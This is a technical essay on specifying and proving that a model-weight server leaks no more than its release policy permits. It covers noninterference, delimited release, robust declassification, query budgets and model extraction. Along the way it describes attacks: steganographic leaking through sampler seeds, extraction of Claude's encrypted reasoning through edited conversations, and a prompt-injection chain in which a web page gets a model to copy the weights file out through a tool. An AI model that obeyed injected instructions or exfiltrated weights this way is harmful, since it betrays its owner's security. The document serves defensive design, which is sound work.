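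A limit in bits is also a poor measure of how valuable the leaked information is. Alvim and colleagues describe a system with 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, that reveals one user's password. An attacker who wants all 10,000 bits is hardly better off, but one who wants any single password now has it. The min-entropy leakage is 10 bits for both attackers. A limit of k bits means that an attacker's expected success, whatever their goal, grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. A limit of 100 bits therefore still protects a 256-bit key well. But a limit of 10 bits or more guarantees nothing against an attacker who starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance, and a single token from the example server can carry 17.6 bits. Bit limits are much better suited to protecting keys and exact copies of files than to protecting a model's abilities.

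### Fixing the source of randomness

Suppose a specification requires the server to answer every prompt with a token that the sampler could have produced with some seed. Both an honest server and one that sends out its weights can satisfy this requirement.

Suppose the model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each for some prompt, and the sampler picks "yes" if its random number u is below 0.5. A dishonest implementation reads the next bit of the weights file, then sets u to 0.2 if the bit is 1 and to 0.8 if it is 0. An honest server could have sent each of these answers, so the implementation complies with the specification while an accomplice collects the weights one bit at a time. Rinberg and colleagues set out to detect this steganography, but here the specification allows it.

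Clarkson and Schneider give a smaller example of the same problem. A system may output 0, 1 or a secret bit h. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so an observer who considers only the set of possible outputs finds nothing wrong. But a programmer may implement the system so that it always outputs h.

The remedy is to make the seed an input. A component with no access to the weights draws r, and the inference stack has to use it. The release R(w, x, r) is then a single sequence of tokens, and any other sequence violates the specification. The specification must also prevent the inference stack from getting a new seed by reporting an error. Otherwise, the stack could report false errors until the sampler produced a particular token.

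Small numerical differences arise between runs, so the specification must either require exactly reproducible arithmetic or tolerate some deviations. Wherever it allows either of two tokens, a dishonest implementation can still leak one bit by choosing between them.

For some observers, fixing the seed makes the property too strict. The storage administrator who sees only c = w ⊕ k, the weights encrypted with a random key, learns nothing about w. But if k stays fixed while w changes, c changes too, so the system fails the two-run test. Probabilistic noninterference solves this by requiring that the probability of each observation be the same for all weights. If k is chosen uniformly at random, every value of c is equally likely whatever w is, so the system passes. Practical ciphers use keys much shorter than the data, so they can only achieve a version in which no efficient observer can tell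 different weights apart. The simulation-based property compares probabilities in the same way. The dishonest sampler would also fail it, because the ideal service draws its own seeds and its answers would not reveal the weights as the sampler's do.

### Properties of pairs of runs

Clarkson and Schneider call the record of one run a trace. Access control is a trace property because an auditor can judge each trace separately. Noninterference requires comparing runs. If a log shows a client asking for 2 + 2 and receiving 4, the auditor must also know what the client would have received from a server with other weights. Clarkson and Schneider call properties of the whole set of possible runs hyperproperties, and every information-flow policy they examined was one.

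Monitoring in production cannot confirm noninterference, because the server always runs with the same weights. Testers need a second run with the same prompts and seed but different weights. To test what a co-tenant can learn, they could replace the weights with random numbers and check whether the co-tenant's measurements change.

Testing the client's view is harder because the testers need two models that have different weights but give the same answers. They can make the second model from the first by reordering the neurons within a layer and adjusting the next layer to match. This rearranges many of the numbers in the file but changes the model's answers only by rounding error. If the client can tell the two servers apart by anything except rounding, the server is leaking information about the file.

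A proof, unlike a test, has to cover all pairs of runs. Two finite runs are enough to refute the deterministic form of noninterference, so a verifier can use self-composition. The verifier combines the program with a copy of itself whose variables are renamed, then proves that the observer's outputs from the two copies always agree when the public inputs are the same and the secrets differ. This turns the hyperproperty into an ordinary trace property of the combined program. Clarkson and Schneider extend the method to any property that a fixed number k of runs can refute, using k copies.

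Verifying a leakage limit can require far more copies of the program. Refuting the claim that a program has at most N outputs takes N + 1 runs with different outputs, which means 200,001 copies for a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000. The output gate avoids this because its proof concerns one run at a time. If the proof shows that every message leaving the gate is one of N permitted values, then log₂ N bits is a valid limit per message for anyone who sees only the messages' contents.

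Hyperproperties also complicate refinement, the usual way to build verified software. Engineers first prove a property of an abstract design, then show that the code refines it, meaning that the code does only what the design allows. Every trace property of the design then carries over to the code, but a hyperproperty may not, because the code may keep only some of the design's possible behaviours, and those may reveal the secret. For example, the dishonest sampler refines the design that allows any seed.

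Observational determinism survives refinement because it leaves no observable choices to the implementation. Murray and colleagues wanted their version of intransitive noninterference to survive refinement too, and found that it had to forbid all nondeterminism visible to any part of the system. The abstract design of a weight server should therefore determine every token from w, x and r. If the design leaves sampling open as an implementation detail, an engineer can prove it secure and then write code that satisfies the design but still leaks information about the weights.

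### What each property costs

Using refinement greatly reduces the effort of a proof. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues built on a correctness proof for a small operating-system kernel that had taken about 25 person-years. They estimate that proving information-flow security on the abstract specification took roughly a tenth of the effort that proving it on the C code would have required.

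Exact leakage calculations have so far suited much smaller programs. *Source-level reasoning* offers a proof system for these calculations and demonstrates it on small examples. Alvim and colleagues show that one natural version of the problem, finding the greatest possible increase in an attacker's chance of guessing the secret, is NP-complete even with the full channel table, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Nobody could write down that table for a large model, so counting outputs is the practical option.

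A weight server will probably need three properties: probabilistic noninterference against co-tenants and network watchers, the simulation-based property against clients, and intransitive noninterference with a counted limit at the gate in case an intruder takes over the inference stack. The cost estimates in the table are relative and all assume the same system.

| Property | Rules out | Permits | Cost to prove |
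|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Reading of the weights by unauthorised programs | An authorised program that sends the weights out | Low; concerns one run at a time |
| Noninterference | Any effect of the weights on what the observer sees | Only output that anyone could compute without the weights | High; concerns pairs of runs |
| Intransitive noninterference | Routes around the gate | Anything the gate forwards | High; includes the scheduler and all shared resources |
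| Observational determinism, relaxed to allow answers | Extra output, and seeds chosen to carry secrets | Anything the answers determine, even if nobody could calculate it | High; also needs an exact release function |
| Simulation-based property | Anything that an attacker could not feasibly compute from the same queries to an ideal service | Everything that an attacker can compute from correct answers | Highest; needs a simulator, probabilities and often cryptographic assumptions |
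| Leakage limit of k bits | Reliable recovery of a random secret much longer than k bits | Any k bits, including the most valuable ones | Low if a gate restricts the outputs; very high for an exact figure |

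## Writing the release policy

A proof of the simulation-based property means little without a release policy, which defines R, the answers that the server is meant to release. The policy lists every weight-dependent output that may leave the server and states who may receive it.

### What, who, where and when

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort release policies by what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A policy that specifies only one of these can fail. Their example policy lets a shop log four digits of a customer's credit card number at each purchase but doesn't specify who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose them gets all 16 digits in four purchases.

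For the example server, the answers might be:

- What: the tokens that the model's own calculation and the given seed produce for the client's prompt, plus a few small fields such as a token count.
- Who: only the owner can change the list of releases. Clients choose their prompts, and therefore influence what each answer reveals, so the policy must also state which other settings they control.
- Where: only at the output gate.
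- When: after the client has logged in, while the request is open, and until the account's quota runs out.

Sabelfeld and Sands leave out "why", because the reasons for a release belong to the design stage, not the code. The owner of a weight server should still write a reason beside each entry, since a reviewer will need it to judge whether the release is worth the risk.

### Delimited release

Delimited release, introduced above with a single release R, makes the "what" precise. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, call each declared release an escape hatch and allow any number of them. If two sets of weights agree on all the releases e₁, …, eₙ declared for an observer, that observer must see the same run, whatever the prompts and seeds:

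if eᵢ(w, x, r) = eᵢ(w′, x, r) for every i, then V(w, x, r) = V(w′, x, r).

Each observer has a separate list, so a policy can declare log-probabilities for a research partner without declaring them for ordinary clients.

The definition is designed to catch laundering, in which a program uses a permitted release to send out something else. Sabelfeld and Myers show this with a payroll program that may publish only the average salary, and the same trick works on weights. Suppose a monitoring page may show the average of a layer's weights, so that staff notice a corrupted file. If the layer's three weights are 2, 3 and 7, the average is 4. A laundering program copies the first weight over the other two and then calls the permitted averaging function, which returns 2. It can publish the whole layer by repeating this with the other weights.

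A reviewer who checks only that every published number came from the averaging function will not catch the dishonest program. Delimited release rules it out because the declared average refers to the weights as loaded. The layers (2, 3, 7) and (3, 2, 7) have the same average, so the page must look the same for both, but the program shows 2 for the first and 3 for the second.

Fixing the seed does not protect a language model's sampler from the same abuse if the policy permits "the output of the sampler". A tampered server can raise one token's logit so high that the sampler picks it whatever the seed, and can spell out the weights file this way. The policy therefore has to trace the release all the way back to the weights:

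yₜ = S(f(w, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), rₜ),

where f is the model's calculation of the logits, S is the sampler, and yₜ and rₜ are the token and the random number at step t. The tampered server violates this policy, because two files that give the same honest answers would produce different tokens.

Sabelfeld and Myers also give rules that a compiler can check automatically, and prove that any program that passes them satisfies delimited release. The main rule forbids a program to change a variable before using it in a declared release. Loading the weights into read-only memory would follow the same principle. The rules are stricter than necessary, since they reject a program that replaces a secret number with its parity (whether it is odd or even) and then releases the result, although this reveals less than releasing the number itself, which is permitted.

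### Mistakes the definition allows

Some policies permit far more than the owner intended. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that if a function f never gives the same result for two different secrets, declaring f(w) also permits the release of w. Suppose an owner declares an encrypted backup of the weights as a release to a storage administrator, and the specification treats the encryption key as fixed. Two models with the same encrypted backup must then be identical, so the server could send the administrator the plain weights without violating the condition. Treating the key as a second secret that can vary removes this loophole, as does using the simulation-based property.

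A release may take an argument from the client, such as a value y to compare with a certain weight. An answer of "no" reveals little, but a client who can try every y will find the weight, in at most 65,535 tests if the weight has 16 bits. Delimited release treats permission for all of these tests as permission to release the weight. If the owner relies on the attack being slow, the policy must limit the number of tests.

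Sabelfeld and Sands propose four checks for any definition of permitted release:

1. Rewriting code that contains no releases, without changing its behaviour, should not change the verdict.
2. With no declared releases, the definition should reduce to noninterference.
3. Declaring another release should not make a secure system insecure.
4. A declared release should not hide a different leak.

Delimited release passes the first three checks but fails the fourth if a tool collects the declarations from the program's code. A debugging branch that returns logits adds them to the list of declared releases even if the branch never runs, and the server could then leak them somewhere else. The owner should therefore keep the list in a separate document, an option that Sabelfeld and Myers mention. *Localized Delimited Release*, by Askarov and Sabelfeld, instead restricts both what the program releases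 and where in the code it does so.

### Deciding each field

Customers pay for the sampled tokens, so the policy has to release them. The main risk of releasing them is distillation. Every other field the policy releases needs its own justification.

Top log-probabilities show how strongly the model preferred its chosen token to the alternatives. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer describes using them as a confidence signal when sorting items into categories. But 20 log-probabilities at two bytes each can carry 320 bits, compared with 17.6 for the token, and attackers have used such values to recover part of a production model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, supports neither log-probabilities nor custom sampling temperatures. Some older models returned log-probabilities, and a reply in *Why doesn't the Responses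 API support logprobs?* confirms a working request for the top 20 from GPT-4.1 nano. An error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* attributes the restriction to reasoning models in general, so fear of extraction may not be the reason for the change.

The policy should cover logit bias, even though it is an input, because it changes what the answers reveal. It lets a customer add a number to a token's logit, for example to ban a word or make it more likely. A customer can measure the gap between two tokens' logits by finding the bias at which one overtakes the other, even if the service returns only tokens. In August 2025, Microsoft listed logit bias as unsupported for reasoning models.

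An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text's meaning, which customers use for search and grouping similar documents. OpenAI still sells embeddings, and *Deprecation notice*, another forum thread, corrects an announcement that the company would retire one of its embedding models. A list of 1,000 numbers at two bytes each can carry 16,000 bits, as much as about 900 tokens. If the numbers come from inside the main model, they also expose its activations. A separate, less valuable model can provide embeddings without exposing the main one.

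Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while working towards an answer. They help customers find mistakes but are also valuable training material for a competitor. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting now returns the raw text and that newer models omit even the summary unless the customer asks. A different model writes the summary, so a policy that allows summaries has to include that model's weights in the release function.

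The customer also receives an encrypted copy of the full reasoning and sends it back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print this copy by editing the earlier conversation. The service now checks that the preceding messages, tools and instructions are unchanged. If they have changed, it returns an error, or drops the reasoning if the developer has chosen that option. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. A policy that permitted "the tokens sampled for any prompt" would have allowed the attack, because Claude would have sampled the printed reasoning in response to the edited prompt.

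An intruder who controls the inference stack could also send out weights in encrypted fields, because the output gate can't distinguish encrypted reasoning from encrypted weights. A field large enough for 10,000 tokens of reasoning could carry about 22 kilobytes of weights. The example server could avoid this by storing the reasoning and having the gate give the client a reference number instead, but it would then keep more customer data.

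Token counts let customers check their bills. Anthropic charges for all reasoning tokens, including those it doesn't show, so the bill reveals the length of the hidden reasoning. A count of up to 100,000 can carry 16.6 bits. Rounding it up to the next hundred leaves 1,000 possible values, or about 10 bits.

A customer's software uses error messages to decide whether to correct a request or try again later. Since September, OpenAI has used separate codes for a customer whose traffic grows too quickly and for a model that is temporarily overloaded, and it sometimes includes a waiting time. An overload code reveals something about other customers' activity, and an intruder could hide data in the waiting time. Free text is riskier, because a faulty program might copy part of its memory into the message. Choosing each error from a fixed list of 16 codes limits it to 4 bits of information.

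Fine-tuning trains a model further on a customer's examples, and the customer can then query the result. Services often report the training loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the examples. For a single token with probability 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, so a policy that withholds log-probabilities may still release them by reporting losses. In May 2026, OpenAI closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and in July it did the same for those that had not recently queried a fine-tuned model. According to *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

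Cache indicators show whether the server reused work from an earlier prompt, which makes a request cheaper. OpenAI has a dashboard for cache use and a tool, generally available since September, that shows why a request missed the cache. Whether a prompt is in the cache depends mainly on earlier prompts, so the indicator reveals little about the weights. But if customers share a cache, the indicator can reveal that someone else sent the same text.

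For the example server, these considerations lead to the following policy for ordinary clients:

| Field | Decision | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled tokens | Release | Within the length limit and the account's quota |
| Top log-probabilities | Withhold | Named partners may receive a fixed number of responses |
| Logit bias | Reject | None |
| Embeddings | Release | Only from a separate model |
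| Reasoning | Release a summary on request | The full text stays on the server |
| Token counts | Release | Rounded up to the next hundred |
| Error messages | Release a code | From a fixed list, with no free text |
| Fine-tuning results | Allow queries to the tuned model | No weights or loss values |
| Cache indicators | Release yes or no | A separate cache for each account |

The leakage limit at the gate has to cover all of these fields. A one-token answer with a rounded count and a cache indicator can carry almost 29 bits.

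### Enforcing a quota

Limiting a partner to a fixed number of log-probability responses requires a reliable counter. If the count is stored in ordinary software, an attacker who restores an old copy of the system also restores the old count.

*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft is an individual submission that expires on 10 March 2027 and, under its status notice, can be cited only as work in progress, so it has no standing as a standard. Das is an independent inventor with a financial interest in the idea. *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-frontier-model-extraction* (2026) discloses a published patent application, with no claims granted so far.

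The draft's principle is "Computation is not authority to release". In its main example, a partner may receive at most 100 log-probability responses and has already had 99. The next request goes through these steps:

1. The model computes the response, which stays inside the protected environment.
2. A protected component checks the model, the recipient, the type of output and the remaining quota.
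3. The component raises the counter from 99 to 100 in one indivisible step, so that two simultaneous requests can't both use the last place.
4. It issues a permission that is valid only for this response.
5. The exit point, which has the same role as the output gate, checks the permission and sends the response.

The model may still compute a 101st response, but that response can't leave the system. Restoring a copy of the software from when the count was 20 doesn't help the attacker, because the protected counter stays at 100. The counter might be in isolated hardware, and it doesn't need a permanent write for every token. A crash between steps 3 and 5 is harder to handle, because it may be impossible to tell whether the response left, and automatically freeing its place could allow an extra release.

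Das acknowledges several weaknesses. A compromised server could label log-probabilities as ordinary text and bypass the counter, so the protected component has to determine the type of output itself. The example server's gate partly does this by accepting only token numbers, but an intruder could still encode log-probabilities as tokens. An insider with full control of the machine can generally bypass the scheme. Nobody has measured the scheme's overhead on a production system, as the accompanying software is a small Python demonstration.

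### Permitted answers can still do harm

The draft does not restrict ordinary answers. Das concedes that customers can use them to train another model, and that known distillation of frontier models has mostly relied on ordinary text. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes attackers who collect thousands of prompts and answers to train a copy at a fraction of the original cost, and rates the difficulty as low to moderate. The draft also lets each provider decide what counts as ordinary. If a provider offers full log-probabilities to everyone, they count as ordinary and the counter no longer protects them.

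A release policy lists the disclosures the owner permits, but it cannot show that they are harmless. Suppose one policy for the example server permits only sampled tokens, while another also permits all 200,000 logits at every step, which amounts to 400 kilobytes per token. By the third of Sabelfeld and Sands's checks, any server that satisfies delimited release under the stricter policy also satisfies it under the looser one, so the owner could add the logits to the list and keep the old proof. Anyone judging a claim that a server "satisfies its release policy" needs to read the list and then estimate what a client could learn from billions of permitted answers.

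## Limiting what attackers gain by choosing the prompts

A release policy fixes which outputs may leave the server, but clients write the prompts, so they help decide what each output reveals. Attackers may also influence a release by, for example, changing a setting, crashing a component or planting text where the model will read it. Robust declassification is a property that limits this influence. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced it for abstract machines that move from state to state. *Enforcing Robust Declassification* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, 2004) applied it to programs, and *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, 2006) added a version for programs that must accept untrusted input.

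This research is about passwords, games and programs spread over several computers, so every application of it to a weight server is an inference, not a published result.

### Passive and active attackers

A passive attacker only observes a system, while an active attacker also interferes with it. A system has robust declassification if active attackers learn no more about the secret than passive ones. Let V(w, a) be everything an attacker sees when the server holds weights w and the attacker takes action a. Then, for all weights w and w′ and all actions a and a′:

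if V(w, a) = V(w′, a), then V(w, a′) = V(w′, a′).

In words, if one attacker action reveals no difference between two secrets, no other attacker action may reveal one.

Myers and colleagues model an attack as code that the attacker inserts into gaps in a trusted program. They consider only fair attacks, in which the inserted code neither reads secrets directly nor declassifies anything, because an attacker who could do either would not need to trick the trusted code. In their simplest example, a program releases a secret z if a variable x is true. An attacker who can set x decides whether the program releases z, and one who can overwrite z can make the program release a different secret. The release is robust only if the attacker can do neither.

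On a query service, the client's action is the prompt. Suppose the two-parameter server holds either (3, 5) or (4, 5), and the client may send 0 or 1:

| Weights | Answer to x = 0 | Answer to x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 3, b = 5 | 5 | 8 |
| a = 4, b = 5 | 5 | 9 |

The two models respond identically to the first prompt but differently to the second, so the server fails. A language model fails in the same way, since two models may both answer "4" to "What is 2 + 2?" but write different poems when asked for one.

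Robustness limits an attacker's influence over what a server reveals, but it does not limit how much the server reveals. To be robust, a server would have to reveal the same thing about its weights whatever the prompt. A server that computes y = 2x + b, with a public slope of 2 and a secret b, does this because every answer reveals b and nothing else, but it loses its whole secret on the first query. A server that sent its weights file to every visitor would also be robust, since no attacker could make it reveal any more.

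### Endorsing the prompt

It is sometimes reasonable to let untrusted people influence what a program releases. Myers and colleagues describe a shop that sells secrets and lets the buyer choose which one to buy. They also describe the game Battleship, in which a player chooses a square and the opponent must reveal whether a ship is there. The player may choose any square but must not be able to make the program reveal two.

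Their solution is endorsement, in which trusted code marks an untrusted value as acceptable. Qualified robustness is the same as the robustness condition, except that it treats each endorsed value as if it could have been anything, so the attacker's choice of that value no longer counts as an attack.

If the two-parameter server endorses x, it satisfies qualified robustness only trivially. Once x can be anything, the lines (3, 5) and (4, 5) have different sets of possible sessions whatever the attacker does. The "if" part of the condition is therefore never true for two different lines, so the condition forbids nothing. The server would satisfy it even with a debugging switch that lets any client print a and b.

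Myers and colleagues give a similar example, in which one release masks another. Sabelfeld and Sands say that qualified robustness fails their fourth check, that a declared release should not hide a different leak. The compiler rules in the 2006 paper are stricter than the definition and would reject the debugging switch, because they forbid untrusted data from determining whether a release happens. A claim of qualified robustness therefore gives more assurance if the code passes those rules.

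*Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) points out a more basic problem for servers. A server is meant to run indefinitely, but under the earlier definitions, a program that never terminates is automatically robust, even if it leaks while it runs.

Another criticism of qualified robustness is that it considers only which outputs are possible. *Secure Typed Languages* (Meyers, 2019) illustrates the danger with a program that publishes either a secret number or a random one from the same range. Any single output could be random, but over many runs the secret appears more often than any other number.

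Askarov and Myers instead track the attacker's knowledge, the set of secrets consistent with everything the attacker has seen so far, and compare only attacks that agree on the endorsed values. The prompts 0 and 1 are different endorsed values, so the definition does not compare them, and the ordinary server passes, as it should. With the debugging switch, a client can send the prompt 0 with the switch off or on. The endorsed value is the same, but the request with the switch on releases more, so the server correctly fails.

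### Inputs that the sender cannot read

Endorsement can cause a leak. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) describes a sealed-bid auction in which Bob can submit "Alice's bid plus one" without being able to read Alice's bid. If the auctioneer endorses Bob's bid, Bob wins at the lowest possible price.

A prompt template could have the same flaw. Suppose the two-parameter server also stores a secret number k = 7 and lets clients write the name of a stored value in place of x. If a client writes "k", the server inserts 7 and returns 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. A client who has already worked out the parameters 3 and 5 can then calculate (26 − 5)/3 = 7. The server applied only the permitted function, but its answer revealed a secret other than those two parameters.

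Cecchetti and colleagues rule this out with transparent endorsement, which allows a program to endorse an input only if the input's author could have read it. The server may therefore endorse a 0 that the client typed, but it must refuse to endorse the 7 that it inserts when the client types "k", because the client cannot read that 7.

Nonmalleable information flow combines this rule with robust declassification. The first half of the definition is the robustness condition, applied to runs that agree on what the program has endorsed so far. The second half swaps the roles of secrets and attacks, so two attacks that have the same effect on trusted data under one secret must have the same effect under any other. The ordinary two-parameter server passes, but the server with the template fails.

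The attack on Anthropic's encrypted reasoning appears to be a real case of this flaw, because the user sent back text they could not read and the service gave it to the model.

Cecchetti and colleagues proved that every program that satisfies their compiler rules has the property, and they adapted a small web application to those rules. An inference stack is much larger, so it is more realistic to start with an output gate. *HyperFlow* (Ferraiuolo, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes a processor designed to enforce nonmalleable information flow and to cover timing, which Myers and colleagues had left out.

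### A requirement that a query service can meet

These definitions imply a weaker requirement, although this is an inference and not a published result. The client may choose the prompt, which is the argument of the release function, but must not control any other part of the release.

To state this precisely, separate the prompts x from everything else the client can influence, s. This includes request settings, the choice of account, crashes that the client can provoke and text left for the model's tools to find. Let R(w, x, r) be the permitted answers to the prompts accepted within the budget, with seed r. For all w, w′, x, r and s:

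if R(w, x, r) = R(w′, x, r), then V(w, x, r, s) = V(w′, x, r, s).

This is delimited release with s added. R does not depend on s, so the client cannot enlarge the release except by choosing prompts. The simulation-based property can include s in the same way.

The requirement should also be easier to prove than robust declassification. Cecchetti and colleagues explain that robustness involves four runs, which combine two secrets with two attacks, because a verifier has to vary the secrets to find the releases and vary the attacks to see whether the releases change. They note that two runs would be enough if the releases were already known. On a weight server they are known, because the owner has listed them in the policy.

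The owner has to fix six things:

| Fixed by the owner | What a client could do otherwise |
|---|---|
| The release function | Replace "sample a token" with "return this row of weights" |
| The model version | Query an internal version that the policy does not cover |
| The fields returned | Turn on log-probabilities with a request setting |
| The seed source | Measure the token probabilities precisely |
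| The budget | Reset the count, or have another client pay |
| The gate's code and settings | Remove the checks |

A company that sells several models can still let clients choose among them. The model's name then becomes part of the argument, and the policy needs an entry for every model on offer.

If a daily quota resets according to the client's clock, an attacker can reset it early by lying about the time. Askarov and Myers describe the same flaw in a service that must withhold new data until a certain time but trusts the time stated in the request, so anyone can get the data early. They suggest that a server check untrusted input first and endorse it only if it passes. For a weight server, the gate could check that the prompt contains only valid tokens, is short enough and comes from an account with budget left.

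A client needs far fewer queries to learn a token's probability if it can choose or see the sampler's seed. Suppose the sampler answers "yes" when its random number u is below the probability p of that token, and a client wants to know p to within about 0.001. A client who can choose u can find p by bisection in 10 queries. A client who can see u but not choose it needs about 2,000, since the gap between the nearest values of u on either side of p shrinks roughly as 2/n after n queries. If u is hidden, the client has to estimate p from the fraction of "yes" answers. For p near 0.5, the standard error is 0.5/√n, so this takes about 250,000 queries.

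An owner who withholds log-probabilities but accepts seeds from clients therefore still reveals most of what the policy was meant to protect. If clients need repeatable answers, the server can compute the seed from a number the client sends and a secret key. The client can then repeat a draw but cannot predict u.

### Adaptive queries

The requirement covers clients who read each answer before writing the next prompt, even though it treats x as a fixed list. Suppose a client follows some strategy, and two models give the same permitted answers at each step. The first prompt is the same for both models because the client has seen no answers yet. If the first t answers match, the strategy produces the same next prompt for both. The two sessions therefore use the same list of prompts, and the requirement applies to that list. This argument assumes that the server has no access to future prompts.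 It also covers strategies that use random numbers, provided both sessions use the same ones.

However, adaptive clients can learn much more from the same number of queries. With the server that reported only whether ax + b was positive, a client learns as much from ten queries chosen by bisection as from 1,023 evenly spaced prompts written in advance. An owner should therefore set the budget by estimating how much the best adaptive strategy could learn, because tests with a fixed list of prompts may greatly underestimate that amount.

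A limit in bits holds whether or not the client adapts its prompts to earlier answers. If each answer has at most M possible values, a strategy can produce at most Mᴺ different sequences of N answers, so the leakage is at most N log₂ M bits.

### Budgets across accounts

If the two-parameter server allows one query per account, a client with two accounts can still work out the line. Cecchetti and colleagues define an attacker as any set of colluding parties. A query budget has to apply to that whole set, because people who copy models do use many accounts at once.

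One solution is to limit the total across all accounts. This works for rare releases, such as log-probabilities for research partners, but not for ordinary answers. The example server sells 250 billion tokens a day, and a limit low enough to hinder an attacker would mean turning away most customers.

The alternative is to assume that no group controls more than m accounts. If each account can receive at most B tokens, a group can receive at most mB. For example, 1,000 accounts with a limit of 10 million tokens each could receive 10 billion tokens. A proof can establish the limit B, but m depends on how well the company checks its customers' identities, so the specification has to list m as an assumption.

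The budget should also cover all versions that share weights, whatever their names. If a new version keeps some layers of the old one, answers from both can help a client recover those layers, so giving each version a fresh budget would double the number of useful answers.

### Budgets that survive restarts

A protected counter stops an attacker from restoring an old count, but the gate must also save the new count before it sends the tokens. If it sends tokens first and saves the count only after every 1,000, a client who finds a prompt that crashes the server can take 999 tokens, trigger the crash and start again from the last saved count, as often as they like.

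The gate can prevent this by reserving tokens before sending them. Suppose the saved count is 40,000. The gate first saves 41,000 and then sends up to 1,000 tokens. If the server crashes after 300, the gate resumes from 41,000. The client has received 40,300 tokens and loses the other 700. The specification can state the rule as an invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment, including during a crash:

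tokens sent ≤ saved count ≤ budget.

Refunds need care because a client who can get one by reporting a failed delivery can receive the same tokens twice or, if the server draws a new seed, a second sample for free.

### Tools that read hostile text

Many models can use tools to open web pages, read files or run programs. This exposes them to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. Suppose a web page tells the model to open the server's weights file and copy it into the answer. If the file tool can reach the weights, the attack works as follows:

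1. The model reads the page and asks the tool for the file.
2. The tool returns part of the file, which becomes part of the next prompt.
3. The model repeats it as ordinary text.
4. The gate checks the tokens, finds them valid and forwards them.

As with the encrypted reasoning, every token is a correct sample for its prompt, so a policy that accepts any prompt permits the theft. The release function was meant for prompts written by outsiders, but this prompt contains the weights. Transparent endorsement would reject it because the web page's author could not read the file.

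The fair attacks of Myers and colleagues suggest a rule. Once a model has read hostile text, a specification should treat the model's tool calls as the attacker's code, which must not be able to read or release secrets. The tools must therefore have no path to the weight files. They should run on separate machines that have no shared storage with the weights, no network route to them, and no credentials for the backups, the key service or the management controllers. Training the model to refuse requests for the weights may make the attack less likely, but it does not meet the rule, which has to hold for every possible tool call.

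Myers and colleagues also forbid gaps for attacker code at points that the program reaches only for some secrets, since the attacker would learn something just from the code running. Whether a model calls a tool depends on its weights, so the call itself releases information about them. The gate should count the call's tokens against the budget and forward them before the tool starts, so that the tool works only with information that has already left the server.

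Someone checking this part of a system should run their own program in the tools' environment and try to reach the weights from there. Asking the model to try is a weaker test, because the model may refuse or fail to find a path that exists.

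## Testing whether permitted answers reveal the parameters

A release policy and a query budget specify which answers a client may collect, but not what the client can calculate from them. In models larger than the two-parameter server, researchers have recovered all the weights of some small networks and one layer of some commercial language models. Nobody has published a way to recover all the weights of a large language model from its answers.

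### From equations to small networks

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, trace the study of model stealing to a 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues. The simplest method is to solve equations. A logistic regression model, for example, turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability p, and a client can undo that last step:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

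Each answer gives one linear equation, so n + 1 well-chosen queries reveal all n weights and b.

Neural networks need more work because they are not linear. Many older ones consist of ReLU neurons, which output max(0, wx + b). An example with one neuron is f(x) = 2 · max(0, 3x − 6), whose output is 0 up to x = 2 and then rises with slope 6. A client who finds the bend learns that b/w = −2, and learns from the slope that the product of the two multipliers is 6. The client can't tell 2 × 3 from 1 × 6, but both versions compute the same function. In larger networks, it is difficult to determine which side of the bend a neuron is active on, a problem cryptographers call sign recovery. The slope increases by 6 at the bend in this example, but it would also increase by 6 if the neuron were active on the left, as in 6 · max(0, 2 − x). With many neurons, an attacker collects bends, works out the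 first layer, and then repeats the process for the next one.

Ito, Miura and Todo review the history of these attacks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov began the cryptographic line of work in 2020, using the network's raw numerical outputs. By 2024, a method existed whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Attacks that use only a label, such as "dog" or "cat", took longer to develop. A 2024 version needed exponential time for sign recovery, which a 2025 version reduced to polynomial time. Ito and colleagues then carried out the whole attack using labels alone, on trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also reports exact sign recovery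 in polynomial time.

Calling the hard-label attack "polynomial" can mislead. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) showed that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, because the attacker has to see it switch off, which becomes exponentially harder with depth. The paper proposed recovering that neuron's weights through the next layer instead. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) found weights that affect a network's output but that current methods can't recover, however many bends the attacker collects.

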